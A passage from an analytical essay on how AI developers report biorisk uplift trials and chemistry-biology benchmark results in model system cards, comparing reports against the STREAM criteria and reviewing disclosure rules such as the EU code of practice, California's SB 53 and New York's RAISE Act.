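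The June card also describes a "tabletop exercise" in which teams of biologists and skilled AI users planned a defence against a crop disease. Three teams included plant disease specialists, three had general microbiologists, and all six had Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which suggests that the model can make up for missing specialist knowledge. That is useful to test, but the exercise didn't measure uplift over working without AI, because every team had the model.

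Graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, instead of 16 hours, but nobody tested this by producing the plans without AI. The software developers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster, so estimates of this kind deserve caution.

The methods section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists uplift trials, but the results come from expert testing and another tabletop exercise. There is no result for an internet-only group. This time the specialist teams did slightly better, but with five or six teams in each exercise, one unusually good team could have changed the result.

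The September card also gives conflicting accounts of which model variant participants used. One passage states that all the risk evaluations used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. A later one states that participants generally used an earlier version without safeguards. The second account is more specific and fits the company's usual practice, but a replicator would have to ask the company which is correct.

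Anthropic gives two general reasons for doing or reporting less. For models that "do not push the frontier", it may skip demanding work such as uplift trials, because the results probably wouldn't change its risk assessment. It may also spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when it already has the necessary safeguards in place. It doesn't state whether either reason explains the missing comparison for Mythos 5.1.

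The first reason only partly fits Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says the model advances the frontier in several areas, but biologists who had tested both models rated it no higher than Mythos 5. The second reason is more convincing for known weapons, since Anthropic already assumes its models can help with those. It doesn't apply to the higher threshold, for novel weapons, which Anthropic decided Mythos 5.1 had not crossed.

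Another possible explanation is that the older tests have become too easy for the models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows AI systems approaching perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on LessWrong, says Anthropic's evaluations for its higher thresholds have drifted from formal tests to "largely vibe checks" for this reason. But high scores on these tests are a poor reason to drop controlled trials. In the April virology trial, people with the model still made more than twice as many critical errors as the benchmark allowed, which left plenty of room to measure improvement.

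The exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, used different tasks, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Because the tasks had changed, comparing the 15 days with the earlier 72.5 could wrongly suggest that AI had become less helpful. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably hadn't crossed the higher threshold, but asks what number would have shown that it had, which is the ninth question.

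OpenAI and Google published even less to judge in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a July survey of seven developers, lists the Claude 4 trial and none for the other six developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The reports on OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from that spring contain biology benchmarks instead of human uplift trials, so the procedure ends at the first question for reports like these.

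### Comparing benchmark reports with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, published in October 2025, compares those two reports and the Claude 4 card with the STREAM criteria. Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti wrote it, and all three had helped write STREAM. They graded only the reporting of benchmarks, not of human uplift studies, so the Claude 4 card's marks don't show how well it describes the planning trial.

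For most benchmarks, two of the three researchers graded the report separately and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. Only one person did the initial grading of the Gemini report. The team sent its judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them.

Sixteen of the 23 criteria in the comparison were fully or partly met by at least one report, but no single report came close to meeting that many on any one benchmark.

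| Report | Most criteria at least partly met for one benchmark |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Each company left out information that another had published. Google gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores without labelled intervals. Google's original chart showed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat earlier Gemini models. When the researchers added expert scores, the chart showed that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest.

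A small change in method can also hide progress. OpenAI used an easier version of the virology test, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

None of the three reports included an example question, a full account of how the company tried to get the model's best performance, or concrete conditions that would have proved its conclusions wrong (the ninth question for uplift trials). Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but didn't explain how the results would combine to change its overall judgement.

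The researchers chose some of the most detailed reports, so the comparison probably makes the industry's reporting look better than it is. It is also old for this field. The researchers recommended grading newer reports, but no later comparison with STREAM seems to exist, and nobody appears to have graded a set of published uplift trials.

### What the law requires

None of the main disclosure rules guarantees the public enough detail to repeat an uplift trial.

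The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice comes closest to a standard for these reports, but it mostly helps the regulator judge them. Companies that sign the code send the EU's AI Office a model report describing their evaluations and results, with samples of inputs and outputs. The code also calls for rigorous and reproducible evaluations, but it has no checklist for human trials, so a company could describe its participants poorly even if it describes its model thoroughly. The public gets at most a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

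California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators when they release a new frontier model. The summaries don't have to include the number of people in each arm of an experiment or what resources the control group could use. Developers may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger public safety, but they must describe and justify what they remove and keep the full version for five years.

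New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, went further by requiring large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. The public would not necessarily have seen those records. Amendments agreed with the governor then revised the act to follow California's model, which relies on published safety frameworks and summaries. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

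Anthropic says its compliance framework covers California's SB 53 and the EU code, among other rules. SB 53 had been in force for five months when Anthropic published its June card, which still gave no scores for the chemistry trial. These rules are therefore unlikely to produce reports that let others repeat an experiment unless regulators ask for more detail.

### Why companies keep their reports short

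McCaslin and colleagues point out that several teams may have to run and review evaluations on a tight commercial schedule. This is a fair excuse for interpreting late results only briefly, but a weak one for leaving out the method. The developer knows the number of groups, the time limit and the control group's resources before the first participant starts, so it can describe them while the trial is running.

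Companies also worry that published test questions could end up in the training data of future models and spoil the test, and that publishing could reveal valuable techniques for getting good performance from a model. These are good reasons to withhold some material, but neither they nor safety concerns justify withholding information about random assignment or what "±" means.

A better argument for brevity is that a decision to release a model rests on many tests, and a full description of each would make an already long document unreadable. The Claude 4 card runs to more than 100 pages, of which the planning trial takes up about one. But the trial doesn't need a chapter. An invented statement shows how little space most of the missing answers would take:

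"We randomly assigned 27 people with science degrees and no laboratory experience to three groups of nine. All of them finished. The control group could use any website, but we blocked chatbots and AI summaries. Two graders, who didn't know the groups, scored every plan. The figures after '±' are standard deviations."
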